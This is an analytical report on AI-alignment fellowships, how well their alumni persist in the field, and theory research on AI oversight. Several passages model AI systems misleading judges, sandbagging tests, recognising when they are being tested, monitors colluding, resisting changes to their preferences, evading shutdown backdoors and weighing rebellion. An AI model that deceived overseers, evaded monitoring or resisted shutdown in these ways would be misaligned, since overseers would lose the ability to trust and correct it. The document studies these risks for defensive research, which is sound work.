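| MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* | Record of papers | 199 fellows from winter 2023–24 to winter 2024–25 | 73% had at least one |
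| *Where do AI safety fellows go* | LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships | 647 people, perhaps a third to half of alumni | About 80% in AI safety |
| PIBBSS, 2022 | Organisers' judgement | 20 fellows | Significant influence on 12 |
| Nora and Dusan, 2023 | Organisers' judgement | 18 fellows | "Lasting commitment", no figure |
| PIBBSS, 2024 | Organisers' judgement | 12 fellows | Several moved into AI safety, no figure |
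| Dovetail, 2025 | Leader's report | 4 fellows | No papers yet |

Neither MATS nor the LinkedIn study reports separate results for MATS's theory fellows. The closest available data are the study's 31 PIBBSS profiles, but most PIBBSS fellows are not mathematicians. Iliad's schemes are too new to have alumni results, and ARC has published none.

The 2024 survey is the only one with a known response rate: 72 of about 157 MATS alumni replied. Of those 72, 56 (78%) were working on alignment, 35 of them in a job or internship and 21 independently. The true share for all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. It is probably below 78%, though by an unknown amount, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

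The definitions were also broad. "Conducting alignment research independently" can describe someone on a two-year grant or someone between jobs. MATS found that 68% had published alignment research "during or since" the programme, most commonly as a post on the forum LessWrong. MATS must have funded much of this work. It also found that 78% thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, though "possibly" is a weak claim.

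The share of MATS respondents working on making AI more capable depends heavily on who is counted. MATS first reported 7%, but the figure fell to 1.4%, or one person, after it removed people who had finished too late or replied too late. Including two alumni who had finished in time but replied too late would have made it 4.1%.

The 2025 employment figures for MATS alumni are unusable. In the most recent group, 94% of the 18 respondents are listed as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% as working at a leading AI company. The categories could overlap, but it is hard to believe that every respondent worked at a leading company, and the accompanying text gives lower figures for safety organisations. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni are more likely to answer the survey, and advises readers to treat the results as an upper bound.

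A separate record of papers, which doesn't depend on who answers a survey, provides a partial check on self-reported publications. Among fellows from winter 2023–24 to winter 2024–25, about 78% of survey respondents reported a publication since MATS, and the record gives 73%. So the survey may not overstate publication rates by much. But the record doesn't show which papers began at MATS, and many of these fellows had published before they arrived.

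An outsider did the LinkedIn study, which removes one source of bias, but it could include only people who listed their fellowship, and someone who has left AI safety may well delete that entry. One reader pointed out that MATS claimed 446 alumni while the study found 218. The sample also included people who were still on a fellowship, all of whom count as working in AI safety. The author used AI tools and quick personal judgement to classify jobs, and called the 80% figure directional. Dhan gave theorists the same figure for MATS alumni who graduated before 2025, but didn't explain how MATS had calculated it.

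None of this shows who would have entered the field anyway. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, has said that the programme emphasises speeding people up over converting them, because it takes a long time to produce a researcher and many drop out. That may be a good use of money, but it means one would expect a high share of alumni to work in the field even if MATS had drawn nobody new into it. PIBBSS's estimate for 2022 is more relevant, because many of those fellows had had little or no previous contact with alignment. But the organisers made the estimate themselves within months of the fellowship, and they acknowledged that it was largely too early to tell who would stay.

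### Three theorists who found a lasting place

Victor Lecomte did his doctorate at Stanford on computational complexity and other parts of theoretical computer science, then joined ARC. In 2024 he co-wrote the paper behind UK AISI's question about defendable functions with Christiano, Jacob Hilton and Mark Xu, and UK AISI has offered other theorists money to continue that work. By 2026 he was helping to develop ARC's method for predicting a network's average output and taking on his own fellows through MATS.

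Eric Neyman took a similar route, coming to ARC, according to MATS, from a doctorate at Columbia on algorithmic Bayesian epistemology, which applies computer science to questions such as how to combine experts' forecasts. In 2025 he wrote up the no-coincidence conjecture for ARC, and Scott Aaronson has since presented it to other complexity theorists. Most of ARC's team began as visitors, but it isn't public whether Lecomte or Neyman did.

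Both joined an organisation that could keep paying them and whose problems resembled ones they already knew how to approach. ARC is a small group and can do this for only a few people. For most visitors it doesn't hire, no other employer wants the same skills.

Yevgeny Liokumovich already had a permanent place to work. He was an assistant professor of mathematics at Toronto when he joined PIBBSS in 2024 to study singular learning theory. The theory's central formula concerns the free energy, a measure of how well a model explains n data points after paying a penalty for complexity. For large n the penalty is roughly

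λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a constant.

In an ordinary model with d parameters, λ is d/2 and m is 1. In a neural network λ is usually smaller, because many settings of the weights give the same function.

If a model predicts y as a × b × x and the true answer is always zero, the model is exactly right whenever a or b is zero, so the perfect settings form two crossing lines. The crossing point is a singularity, and it makes λ equal to 1/2 and m equal to 2. With 10,000 data points, the first two terms come to 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4, whereas an ordinary model with two parameters would have a penalty of 9.2. Theorists often ignore the constant because it doesn't grow with n, but it could matter a good deal when the penalty is only 2.4.

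Liokumovich worked on that constant, a natural problem for someone trained in geometry. PIBBSS thought he might otherwise never have found a subject in alignment that suited him. He planned to keep collaborating with interpretability researchers and perhaps to supervise doctoral students in AI safety. If he did, one summer's stipend may have led to a research group, but PIBBSS doesn't appear to have published a follow-up.

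### Checking the fellows after two years

No fellowship for theorists has a persistence rate, although the 24 months needed to measure one have passed for several. PIBBSS took 50 fellows between 2022 and 2024, and the last of them finished in September 2024. Their names and most of their projects are public, so an evaluator could check all 50 in a week or two, beginning with the dozen or so whose work was mainly mathematical. Of the people discussed here, Liokumovich should be looked up first. Soto has continued in alignment as an experimenter, but he had already written about the subject before his fellowship.

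Lecomte and Neyman have done new alignment work that people outside ARC have read and used, which is the best evidence of sustained research in any of these schemes. Their cases don't settle the test, because ARC still pays them and we don't know what they would work on with other funding. We also don't know how many visitors left ARC and continued alignment research elsewhere. ARC could publish that number without naming anyone.

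MATS is best placed to produce a proper rate, because it already records its fellows' papers and its cohorts up to summer 2024 are old enough. It would have to mark which fellows had theory mentors, set aside papers that began at MATS, and look up the people who have published nothing. The 39 people on the summer 2026 waiting list who ticked theory came close to getting in, so they would make a good comparison group in late 2028, provided MATS leaves out any it admits later.

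The residents of early 2026 are due for a check in February 2028. The autumn cohorts of MATS and the Iliad Fellowship finished on 4 December 2026, so their check is due in December 2028, or later for fellows who stay on.

Dovetail's first fellowship is due in 2027, and it is the only one with a published budget. Altair expected to spend about $60,000, including the website and some editing, on four fellows over seven months, and had not decided on his own salary. If one of the four is still doing alignment research with other funding in 2027, Dovetail will have recruited that person for about $60,000 plus Altair's time.

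## Bringing in economists

Some programmes recruit economists for alignment research, where they use the theory of incentives and information to design rules under which an AI system does what people want even if its own aims differ from theirs. Others recruit economists to study how AI affects wages, jobs and growth, which matters but doesn't make AI systems safer.

Recruiters often advertise alignment research together with research on AI's economic and policy effects. Cambridge AI Safety Hub invited economics students at Columbia University to a summer mentorship programme and listed five sample projects, including one on what kinds of penalty might deter a language model and another on whether Australia could turn its clean energy into computing capacity and influence over AI governance. Anthropic's fellows programme is best known for safety experiments, but it also has an economics stream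 with suggested projects on AI's economic effects. An evaluator therefore has to classify each project separately rather than rely on the programme's name.

### How often a judge must check

Economists would call alignment a principal–agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent whose work is hard to observe. Suppose an AI system, the reporter, writes code and reports whether it works. A judge normally approves the reports, and each approval is worth 10 points to the reporter. Misleading the judge about faulty code is worth another 6 points, perhaps because earlier training favoured confident answers. The judge checks a fraction p of the reports, and a check always reveals the truth. A reporter caught misleading the judge loses 20 points instead of gaining 10.

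An honest reporter gets 10 points. A misleading one gets, on average,

6 + 10(1 − p) − 20p = 16 − 30p.

The judge has to check more than 20% of reports (p > 1/5) for honesty to be the better strategy. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for this threshold, which is the gain from misleading (here 6) divided by the gap between the reward and the penalty (here 30).

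A harsher penalty reduces the checking needed to deter misleading reports, and taking points from a machine uses no resources. With a penalty of 50 points, the share of reports that must be checked falls to 10%. Suppose, though, that the judge is another AI system, which earns 10 points for catching a misleading report, loses 1 point for every check and loses another 2 if the report was honest. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than a quarter of reports are misleading. If the reporter misleads less often than that, the judge stops checking, and the reporter again gains by misleading. Under the original penalty, the two systems reach a balance when the reporter misleads a quarter of the time and the judge checks a fifth of the reports. Raising the penalty to 50 halves the amount of checking but leaves the share of misleading reports at a quarter.

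Training doesn't reliably settle at this balance either, so Agarwal and colleagues, computer scientists at Princeton, adjust the rewards of both systems throughout training. They tried this on a small language model, with one copy writing code and another checking it, and reduced false solutions by up to 52%.

The judge could also commit in advance to checking a set share of reports, as the principal does in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026). A judge bound to check 21% of reports would keep this reporter honest. Nearly every check would then find nothing wrong, so whoever paid for the checks would be tempted to cut them.

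Which claims the judge checks also matters. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) considers a model that has to state which factors influenced a hiring decision. If the judge mostly checks the factors that the model calls important, the model does best by reporting that no factor mattered. If the model gets a bonus for each factor it reports, it exaggerates factors that had no influence.

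Rewarding a model for accuracy doesn't guarantee honest reports if the same reports also win approval, according to *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026). Suppose a model believes that its code is safe with probability 0.7, the judge approves anything reported at 0.8 or above, and the model loses the square of its error. Reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 raises its expected loss by 0.01, so it will exaggerate if approval is worth more than that. If the judge knows that approval is worth exactly 0.01 to the model, it can raise the threshold to 0.9 and approve only models whose belief is at least 0.8.

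### Where an AI system differs from an employee

The example assumed that a check always reveals the truth, but people can't count on that when a system is more capable than they are. If a check exposes only one misleading report in ten, a dishonest reporter whose every report is checked loses 3 points on average, less than the 6 it gains by misleading. The judge needs checks that expose misleading reports at least a fifth of the time. Debate is meant to provide better checks, so economic theory complements the work of complexity theorists but can't replace it.

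The reporter's preferences may not be stable either. If its gain from misleading ranges from 2 to 24 points depending on how a request is worded, the rate of checking needed to deter it ranges from 7% to 80%. If the gain exceeds 30 points, no amount of checking deters it.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that economists can still describe AI systems as having preferences. These can be understood as whatever training has rewarded, or only as a compact description of consistent behaviour. Some experiments have found that language models' choices become more consistent as the models get larger. The authors accept that preferences measured this way can depend on the prompt, in which case their results hold for a given prompt.

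Elad Hazan, one of the Princeton group and an entrant in ARC's matrix contest, assumes less. In *Alignment as equilibrium design* (2026), he uses "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more or less likely. This avoids claims about what a model wants, but it weakens the comparison with deterrence. A person who has never been caught may obey the law because they can foresee the punishment. A penalty that works only through training directly affects only the misbehaviour that the judge catches, and economics doesn't predict how far the effect will generalise to other cases.

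Employers also have little control over their employees' preferences, whereas developers can change a model's preferences through further training. UK AISI points out that a model aware of this may try to avoid being changed, and asks how that would affect a debate. Developers' control over a system can also help them, because they can give it unlimited rewards at no cost and decide what it remembers.

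### What the Alignment Project asked economists

UK AISI's economics questions fall under four headings: information design, mechanism design, bounded rationality, and collusion and commitment. Information design is the study of what information to give to whom, when people will act on it. One question is whether, if we know a model is trying to deceive us, restricting the form of its messages could make it worthwhile for the model to reveal more. Another concerns forecasts that change the event they predict. For example, a model rewarded for accuracy might predict a bank run because the prediction would cause one.

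Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules for people who have private information and their own aims. In this area UK AISI asks, among other things, what happens if developers train a system to care only about the immediate future. Such a system has less reason to seek power, but it may be less useful. UK AISI also asks about collusion, which matters whenever one AI system monitors another. Two systems that can show each other their code may be able to make promises that people can't. The staff also ask what "independent" would have to mean for such monitoring to work.

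These questions are less well defined than the ones for complexity theorists, who can start by improving a known bound. Several are about how to model something, which makes them harder for a newcomer to try in an afternoon. But they suit good economic theorists, who spend much of their time deciding what to leave out of a model. AI systems are also less likely to solve them quickly.

### The Bergemann–Morris project

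Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are among the best-known theorists of mechanism and information design. AISI says the project it funded has two lines of work. One models how an AI system adapts to a user's preferences over time. The other, memory design, studies how developers could shape a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets.

Limiting what a system remembers can take the place of a judge's checks. Suppose one task in five is a test, and the system can neither tell which tasks are tests nor remember how many it has had. It then faces a 20% chance of being watched on every task, the rate at which honesty became the better choice in the earlier example. If it learns to recognise tests, it faces no risk of being watched on the other four tasks.

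The project's first paper, by Bergemann, Koh and Morris, came out on 2 September 2026, about six months after the government announced the grants. It deals with a designer who doesn't know an AI system's preferences or abilities. The theory depends on a system being able to hide an ability but not fake one it lacks.

This leads to a result about sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. If more capable systems are better aligned, the developer can give wider permissions to those that score well. Capable systems then have no reason to hide their ability, weaker ones can't imitate them, and in the simplest model the developer does as well as if it had known everything from the start. If more capable systems are worse aligned, the developer would want to restrict high scorers, so a capable system does better by failing the test. Testing is then useless, and the developer should give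 every system the same permissions. Many companies now tie permissions to test results, so it would be useful to know which case they are in.

In another example, about scalable oversight, a strong system has to choose a number, such as the share of a budget to spend on repairs, and the right answer could be anywhere from 0 to 1. A weak monitor can detect the strong system's bias but not the right answer, and is itself biased toward answers that are 0.1 too high. The table applies the formulas of Bergemann and colleagues here, measuring the human's loss as the average squared error.

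| What the monitor may do | Loss if the strong system is unbiased | Loss if it aims 0.3 too high |
|---|---|---|
| Let the strong system decide, or impose an answer of 0.5 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Limit the range of answers | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set the strong system's rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

How much power the human should give the monitor therefore depends on the chance that the strong system is biased. If that chance is below about 9%, the monitor should make only the yes-or-no choice. Between about 9% and 12%, it should limit the range, and above about 12%, it should set the rewards.

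Bergemann and colleagues then construct a menu of reward rules that produces the right answer every time, even if the human knows only roughly how biased the monitor might be. The menu deters the monitor from misstating the strong system's bias, because a misstatement will sometimes lead the strong system to choose a number far outside the sensible range, which leaves the monitor worse off than an accurate report would. In the model, the monitor always reports accurately, so the strong system never makes such a choice. A real monitor could misjudge the bias, though, and if it underestimated it by 0.05, the strong system would give the extreme answer about 5% of the time, so the mechanism should be tested before anyone deploys it.

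The authors call the paper preliminary and its examples deliberately stylised. They also acknowledge that their theory is static, with the designer setting the rules once. An economist who designs electricity markets soon discussed this limitation on the economics blog Knowledge Problem. The post, *What transactive energy already knows*, reports that the paper went viral on social media and argues that AI governance needs rules that correct themselves continuously, as prices do in a market that clears every few minutes. By October, *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), a study of the dynamic case, had cited the paper. Few other Alignment Project grants have probably found outside readers so quickly.

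The project's promised work on memory is harder to find. Andrew Koh, the third author, had already co-written a paper on memory in 2025, before the grant. Koh works at Columbia and Google DeepMind and had already written about the economics of AI agents, so Koh may have drawn Bergemann and Morris to the subject at least as much as the grant did. Bergemann and Morris have also continued their usual research. *Information Design and Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2026) deals with ordinary screening problems, such as that of a seller who doesn't know what buyers will pay.

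### The Center for AI Safety's two fellowships

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, ran an AI and Society Fellowship for economists, lawyers and scholars of international relations from 1 June to 21 August 2026. Fellows received $25,000, travel and two meals a day, according to its *AI and Society Fellowship* (2026). They did not need to have worked on AI before.

The summer fellowship was open to professors and let them choose their own questions, but the suggested topics were the distribution of wealth and power, public oversight of AI companies, and competition between states. An economist could have proposed a project on incentives for AI systems, though the advertisement did not list that topic. One of the fellows, Christian Turner of the University of Georgia School of Law, planned to work on AI governance. Most of the fellowship's output will probably not count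 as alignment research.

The Center for AI Safety presents the programme as a successor to its 2023 fellowship for philosophers, which it credits with more than 25 papers, a special issue of a leading journal, several workshops and a forthcoming book. The earlier fellowship was longer and more generous, offering doctoral students and postdocs $60,000 each from January to August, as well as student fees and help with housing (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022, *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*). About a dozen philosophers took part.

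Twenty-five papers from a dozen people in a few years is impressive, but the count doesn't measure how many of them continued this work after the fellowship. The Center had already counted 18 papers awaiting publication, so most of the total came from the fellowship itself. Not all the papers were about alignment. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini of Rutgers, for example, worked partly on the wellbeing of AI systems, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Cameron Kirk-Giannini*.

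At least two of the fellows have clearly continued working on alignment. Elliott Thornley, who also won a prize for work on the shutdown problem, is now at MIT and offered to mentor students on the Cambridge programme. The project is about whether a misaligned but risk-averse system would settle for a likely, modest payment instead of attempting a rebellion that would probably fail. Suppose the payment is certain and worth 1 unit, while rebellion has a 1% chance of bringing 1,000. A system that maximises its average payoff would rebel, because rebellion brings 10 units on average. But one that values x units at √x would take the payment, because it values the payment at 1 and rebellion at only about 0.3.

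Simon Goldstein, another 2023 fellow, wrote a 2025 paper with Harvey Lederman on what it means to say that ChatGPT wants something. Bergemann and colleagues rely on that paper to argue that a system's preferences depend on its instructions. So work by a philosopher from one scheme has helped economists in another without anyone at either scheme having to arrange it.

### Cooperative AI and the computer scientists

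The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on how AI systems deal with one another and with people. It chose 14 doctoral fellows from 240 applicants in 2026, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. All receive budgets for conferences and computing, and the highest-ranked also get up to $40,000 a year towards living costs for up to three years. Some of the projects are plainly alignment research, such as one on detecting collusion between AI agents.

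None of the 14 fellows describes themselves as a doctoral student in economics. Most are computer scientists, a few of whom work on game theory, and several had already taken part in MATS. One fellow, Tianyi Qiu, had worked with alignment groups at Berkeley and Anthropic. Qiu's paper on scoring language models by how well their answers predict each other's resembles an example in Bergemann and colleagues, who discuss it at length. The foundation is supporting useful research, but mostly by people who had already chosen to work on alignment.

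The Cooperative AI Foundation's larger grants follow the same pattern. Those it listed up to December 2024 include $233,264 for Ariel Procaccia at Harvard, to study how an AI system should combine many people's preferences, and $347,424 for Michael Wellman and Mithun Chakraborty at Michigan, to measure cooperation. All three specialize in economics and computation, a branch of computer science that shares much of its theory with economics. They are probably easier to recruit than economists because they already publish at conferences and work on algorithms.

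The two groups meet at EC, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on economics and computation. For 2026, it accepted *Friend or Foe*, in which the economists Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang ask when someone should delegate a decision to an AI system whose alignment is unknown. They posted the paper in September 2025, five months before the Alignment Project announced its grants, so at least some economists came to the subject without that money.

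### What holds economists back

EC also lets economists share their work formally without the long wait for a journal. Yamashita, a theorist at Osaka University, and co-authors presented one paper at EC and several other conferences in 2022. An extended abstract came out before the journal *Theoretical Economics* listed the paper as forthcoming. A wait of several years can outlast most of the grants described here, and an article on today's AI systems may have outdated examples by the time it is in print.

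Theory journals also reward generality. Bergemann and colleagues handled this well by proving general results about private information and then applying them to AI. An economist who starts from a particular training method may write something more useful to a developer but harder to publish. Recruiters could help by accepting working papers as final output. By contrast, the Center for AI Safety particularly wanted projects with results in three to six months, which favours essays and early drafts over theorems.

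Funding draws economists towards studying AI's effects on the economy rather than alignment. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) commits $200m to research on how society can prepare for those effects. That is more than five times the £27m in the Alignment Project, which covers every discipline. An earlier Anthropic scheme gave economists $10,000 to $50,000 for work they could finish in six months, and helped them use the company's data. Microsoft has fellows who study productivity, jobs and the spread of AI between firms.

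An applied economist would be sensible to take such money, since the data are new, the methods are familiar, and colleagues can judge the results. Most applied economists would never have worked on mechanism design for AI systems, so the pull of this money matters more for doctoral students, who haven't yet chosen a field, and for theorists who could model either a labour market or a misaligned machine. Alignment funders can't match $200m, but theorists need little data, and teaching relief may matter more to them than a larger grant.

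### Which of them have stayed

The 2023 philosophy fellowship is the only one of these schemes whose 24-month check has clearly come due, in August 2025. Two of its roughly 12 fellows (17%), Thornley and Goldstein, are known to have continued. The true figure could easily be much higher, because nobody appears to have published a follow-up of the rest. According to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety*, Open Philanthropy's grant for the fellowship was $1.43m, which also paid for a workshop and some prizes. That is at most about $120,000 per fellow, or $720,000 for each of the two known to have continued. Looking up the dozen philosophers would take an afternoon and could change the second figure by a factor of three, since it would be $240,000 if six had continued.

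It is too early to tell whether Bergemann and Morris will keep working on alignment. Independent economists have read their September alignment paper, but the AISI grant paid for it. If the grant lasts a year, an evaluator should check in early 2029 for a later paper on AI systems written without AISI's money, especially one on the dynamic case. The evaluator should count Koh separately, because someone who already worked on AI and has a post at Google DeepMind would probably have continued without the grant.

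The 2026 AI and Society fellows are due to be evaluated in August 2028, excluding projects on jobs, law and international politics. The Cooperative AI fellows who receive three years of support won't be due until about 2031, and few of them came from outside the field.

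## University groups and permanent posts

A grant for a university group pays for students and postdocs over several years and leaves most of the choice of questions to the professor, whereas a project grant pays a theorist to work on a question chosen in advance. A university group can spend months looking for a good problem and drop one that turns out to be badly stated. Its students learn alignment as their first research subject, and some will later teach it to their own students.

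The university normally pays most of a tenured professor's salary, so a funder can keep a senior theorist working on alignment for much less than a new post would cost. The professor still has a job when the grant ends, and can therefore continue with alignment or easily drop it.

### Scott Aaronson's group in Austin

After two years on leave with OpenAI's Superalignment team, Scott Aaronson returned to his permanent post at UT Austin and set up a group on theory and alignment. A $1.65m grant from Coefficient Giving funds the group for three years. In late 2025 he was looking for doctoral students, and for one or more postdocs to fill two-year posts starting in autumn 2026.

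The three-year grant from May 2025 runs out around mid-2028, but a student who arrived in autumn 2026 will probably finish around 2031. The university could then pay the student to teach, which leaves less time for research, or Aaronson could find other money. He also supervises students in quantum computing, so that money might well be for another subject. A funder that wants trained alignment theorists should promise to support each student until graduation.

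Permanent funding is expensive. An endowment that pays out 4% a year would need about $14m to provide $550,000 a year indefinitely. An endowment would also tie the funder to one university for decades, in a subject that has changed a great deal since 2023. A five-year grant with a renewal decision in the third year would give students most of the same security.

Aaronson has no systematic answer to what theorists can do, so he needs problems from other people. He would like his group to be "a sort of theory consulting shop" for alignment researchers, and has offered to let them present their problems to the group.

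Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) supplied one such problem. Having the training data as well as the weights might help someone understand a trained model, and Neyman asked whether a short digest of the training process would always help as much. Aaronson's possible counterexample uses the arithmetic behind the RSA cipher. The training data is an enormous whole number x, and the model is the remainder when 5ˣ is divided by N, the product of two secret primes. The task is to find the remainder when 4ˣ is divided by N.

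If N is 3 × 7 = 21 and x is 1,001, then 5ˣ and 4ˣ leave remainders of 17 and 16 when divided by N. Both can be found from a short digest of x, its remainder on division by (3 − 1) × (7 − 1) = 12. That digest is 5, and 5⁵ and 4⁵ also leave 17 and 16. Such a digest also exists for a large N, but nobody knows how to compute it, or any other that works for every base, without factoring N.

Aaronson has also asked what it would mean for a backdoor to be unremovable. A developer might hide a shutdown command in a model's weights so well that the model couldn't find it, but the model could still wrap itself in a program that blocks anything resembling such a command. Nobody has a good definition of a backdoor that a model could remove only by giving up useful abilities.

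### ARC's no-coincidence conjecture

One of the group's papers grew out of Paul Christiano's no-coincidence conjecture. The conjecture is based on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a question about reversible circuits, in which no step loses information. The circuit takes and returns 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing such an output, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none do is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or one in 10⁴⁴⁵.

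A circuit that flips every bit has this property because it turns the zeros into ones. As in the version for networks, ARC conjectures that whenever a circuit has the property, there is a short certificate explaining why that a fast program can check. The program may wrongly accept at most 1% of random circuits. Without this allowance for error, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

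ARC chose reversible circuits after two earlier versions failed. It first considered ordinary circuits with a single output bit and asked why one might always output 1. But deep random circuits of this kind mostly give the same output for every input, so always outputting 1 was not a coincidence that needed explaining. A program could also check the property well enough by trying a few inputs, without any certificate. Adding output bits solved only the second problem. Reversible circuits solved both, but they don't much resemble the networks alignment researchers want to understand.

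### Which random networks the conjecture fits

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), John Dunbar, then an undergraduate in Austin, and Aaronson worked out which random neural networks avoid the first problem, correlated outputs for different inputs. The correlation dies away exponentially with depth if the activation function, which each neuron applies to its input, is nonlinear and its average over a standard bell curve is zero. Otherwise, a deep network's outputs stay correlated.

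The proof follows the correlation k between the network's values for two inputs. Each layer replaces k with a new value C(k), where C is a power series whose coefficients are never negative and add up to 1. Its constant term is

C(0) = (average of σ)² / (average of σ²).

When the average of σ is zero, k = 0 is a fixed point, and the shape of the curve makes every starting value between −1 and 1 move towards it. Otherwise, even uncorrelated values become correlated in the next layer.

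ReLU, the function in ARC's estimation contest, fails because its average is 1/√(2π), about 0.399, rather than zero. Subtracting that constant fixes the problem. The written version of Aaronson's talk incorrectly gives the constant as 1/√π, about 0.564. The table applies the paper's recurrence for very wide networks to two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5.

| Activation function | Correlation after ten layers | Eventual correlation |
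|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.90 | 1 |
| ReLU − 1/√(2π), as in the paper | 0.05 | 0 |
| ReLU − 1/√π, as in the talk | 0.32 | 0.29 |

Aaronson's example of a function that already works, "the usual sigmoid", is also ambiguous. The paper uses tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1 and averages zero. Many people use "sigmoid" to mean the logistic function, which doesn't work because it ranges from 0 to 1 and averages a half.

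The paper's statement of the conjecture for networks also seems to contain an error. The network takes n input values, each 1 or −1, and gives n outputs, and the coincidence is that no input makes every output negative. Each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs has about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of making every output negative, so on average about one does. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks will have no such input by chance. The conjecture requires certificates for all of these networks but allows them for at most 1% of random networks. The talk uses 2n input values, which makes the coincidence rare, so its version is a better starting point for anyone taking up the problem.

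The theorem applies only to untrained networks that are exponentially wider than they are deep, and it relies on an approximation that ignores some small effects of finite width. It shows only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small, whereas for random reversible circuits it is exponentially small. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

No clear successor by other authors had appeared by early December 2026. The nearest thing to outside work is an older piece by Glauber De Bona, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, posted in March 2025. It shows, under an extra assumption, that ARC's version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones. UK AISI lists a proof of the conjecture among its open problems.

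In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to outperforming random sampling, the goal behind its estimation contest. *Competing with sampling* explains that ARC made the change because the new goal is more concrete and closer to practical use. ARC would still want to know if the conjecture were false, because it might then stop believing that networks can be fully explained. A university group can keep working on such a problem after the people who posed it have turned to other work.

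### Debate from 2018 to 2025

Debate has attracted many more theorists. The 2018 proposal assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Real models have limited computing power, so a debater can hide a flaw too well for its opponent to find. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, then at Google DeepMind, dealt with this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). Their protocol lets an honest debater with limited computing power win, but the debater has to write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. For a large program, that means documenting how every part works in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In the original protocol, the debaters only had to look closely at one part.

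Prover-estimator debate, which the same three authors published in June 2025, brings back that ability. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither system can find the flaw in an argument, the estimator can assign low probabilities and win, so hiding a flaw no longer helps the prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of software testing, where a reviewer who can't find a bug can still doubt the code until its author provides enough tests.

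The stability condition is a drawback because it makes some correct arguments lose. The first definition of stability, which was faulty, used the probability of each subclaim given the others, whereas the corrected one uses each subclaim's probability on its own. Three theorists, Lijie Chen of Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of Austin, repaired the definition. The revised paper came out in July 2026, 13 months after the original. Aaronson's grant funds Li, and a National Science Foundation institute supports Xun.

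### How a debater can catch a lie without finding it

Those three then wrote a successor with Brown-Cohen. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses an example in which a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the first debater, Alice, says that 66 support her claim. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. The second debater, Bob, can pick one of the 66 at random and, without knowing which ones she is wrong about, have at least a 17-in-66 chance (about 26%) of picking one of them.

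If Alice had said that exactly 50 papers supported her, a single false statement could have changed the result, and Bob's chance of finding it would have been 2%. The new protocol makes her lose if her argument is this sensitive. Fractional block sensitivity, ρ, measures this exactly. Bob has at least a 1 in ρ chance of finding a false subclaim, and ρ is about 4 for the argument with 66 papers.

The subclaim Bob chooses becomes the next claim to debate, and after d rounds his chance of reaching a false statement that the judge can check is at least 1/ρᵈ. If each claim is split into 99 subclaims, three rounds lead to about 970,000 possible final statements, but Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one. About 190 repeated debates would catch a dishonest Alice with 95% probability.

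Prover-estimator debate rewards honesty only on average over many questions, and the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's. Under Li and colleagues' new rules, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgment as a black box, using only people's answers to questions, so a substantially better protocol would have to drop that assumption.

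The measure ρ is essentially one that Aaronson defined in a 2008 paper on quantum computing. He isn't an author of the debate paper, and there is no record of how its authors came across the connection. But a student is more likely to notice such a link in a group whose leader knows both subjects.

### Who else has taken up debate

Two established complexity theorists, Ilan Newman of Haifa and Mario Szegedy of Rutgers, joined the original authors to study how much a judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a computation with about a million logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads 23 bits: 20 for the gate's number, one for its output and two for its inputs.

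The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it does not address the problem of hidden flaws. But it gives complexity theorists a reason of their own to study debate. If someone found a problem in NP with n input bits for which the judge had to read at least log₂ n + 6 bits, any circuit solving it would need at least 8n gates. The best known bound of this kind is about 5n, and improving it is a central open problem in their field.

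The strongest sign of outside interest is *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), a paper by three MIT cryptographers. They object that debate requires two AI systems of equal ability, one of which tells the truth, and instead use a single system that has to prove its answer to the judge. Earlier work had shown that some computations that rely on human judgments have no efficient proof of this kind, so they look for computations that do.

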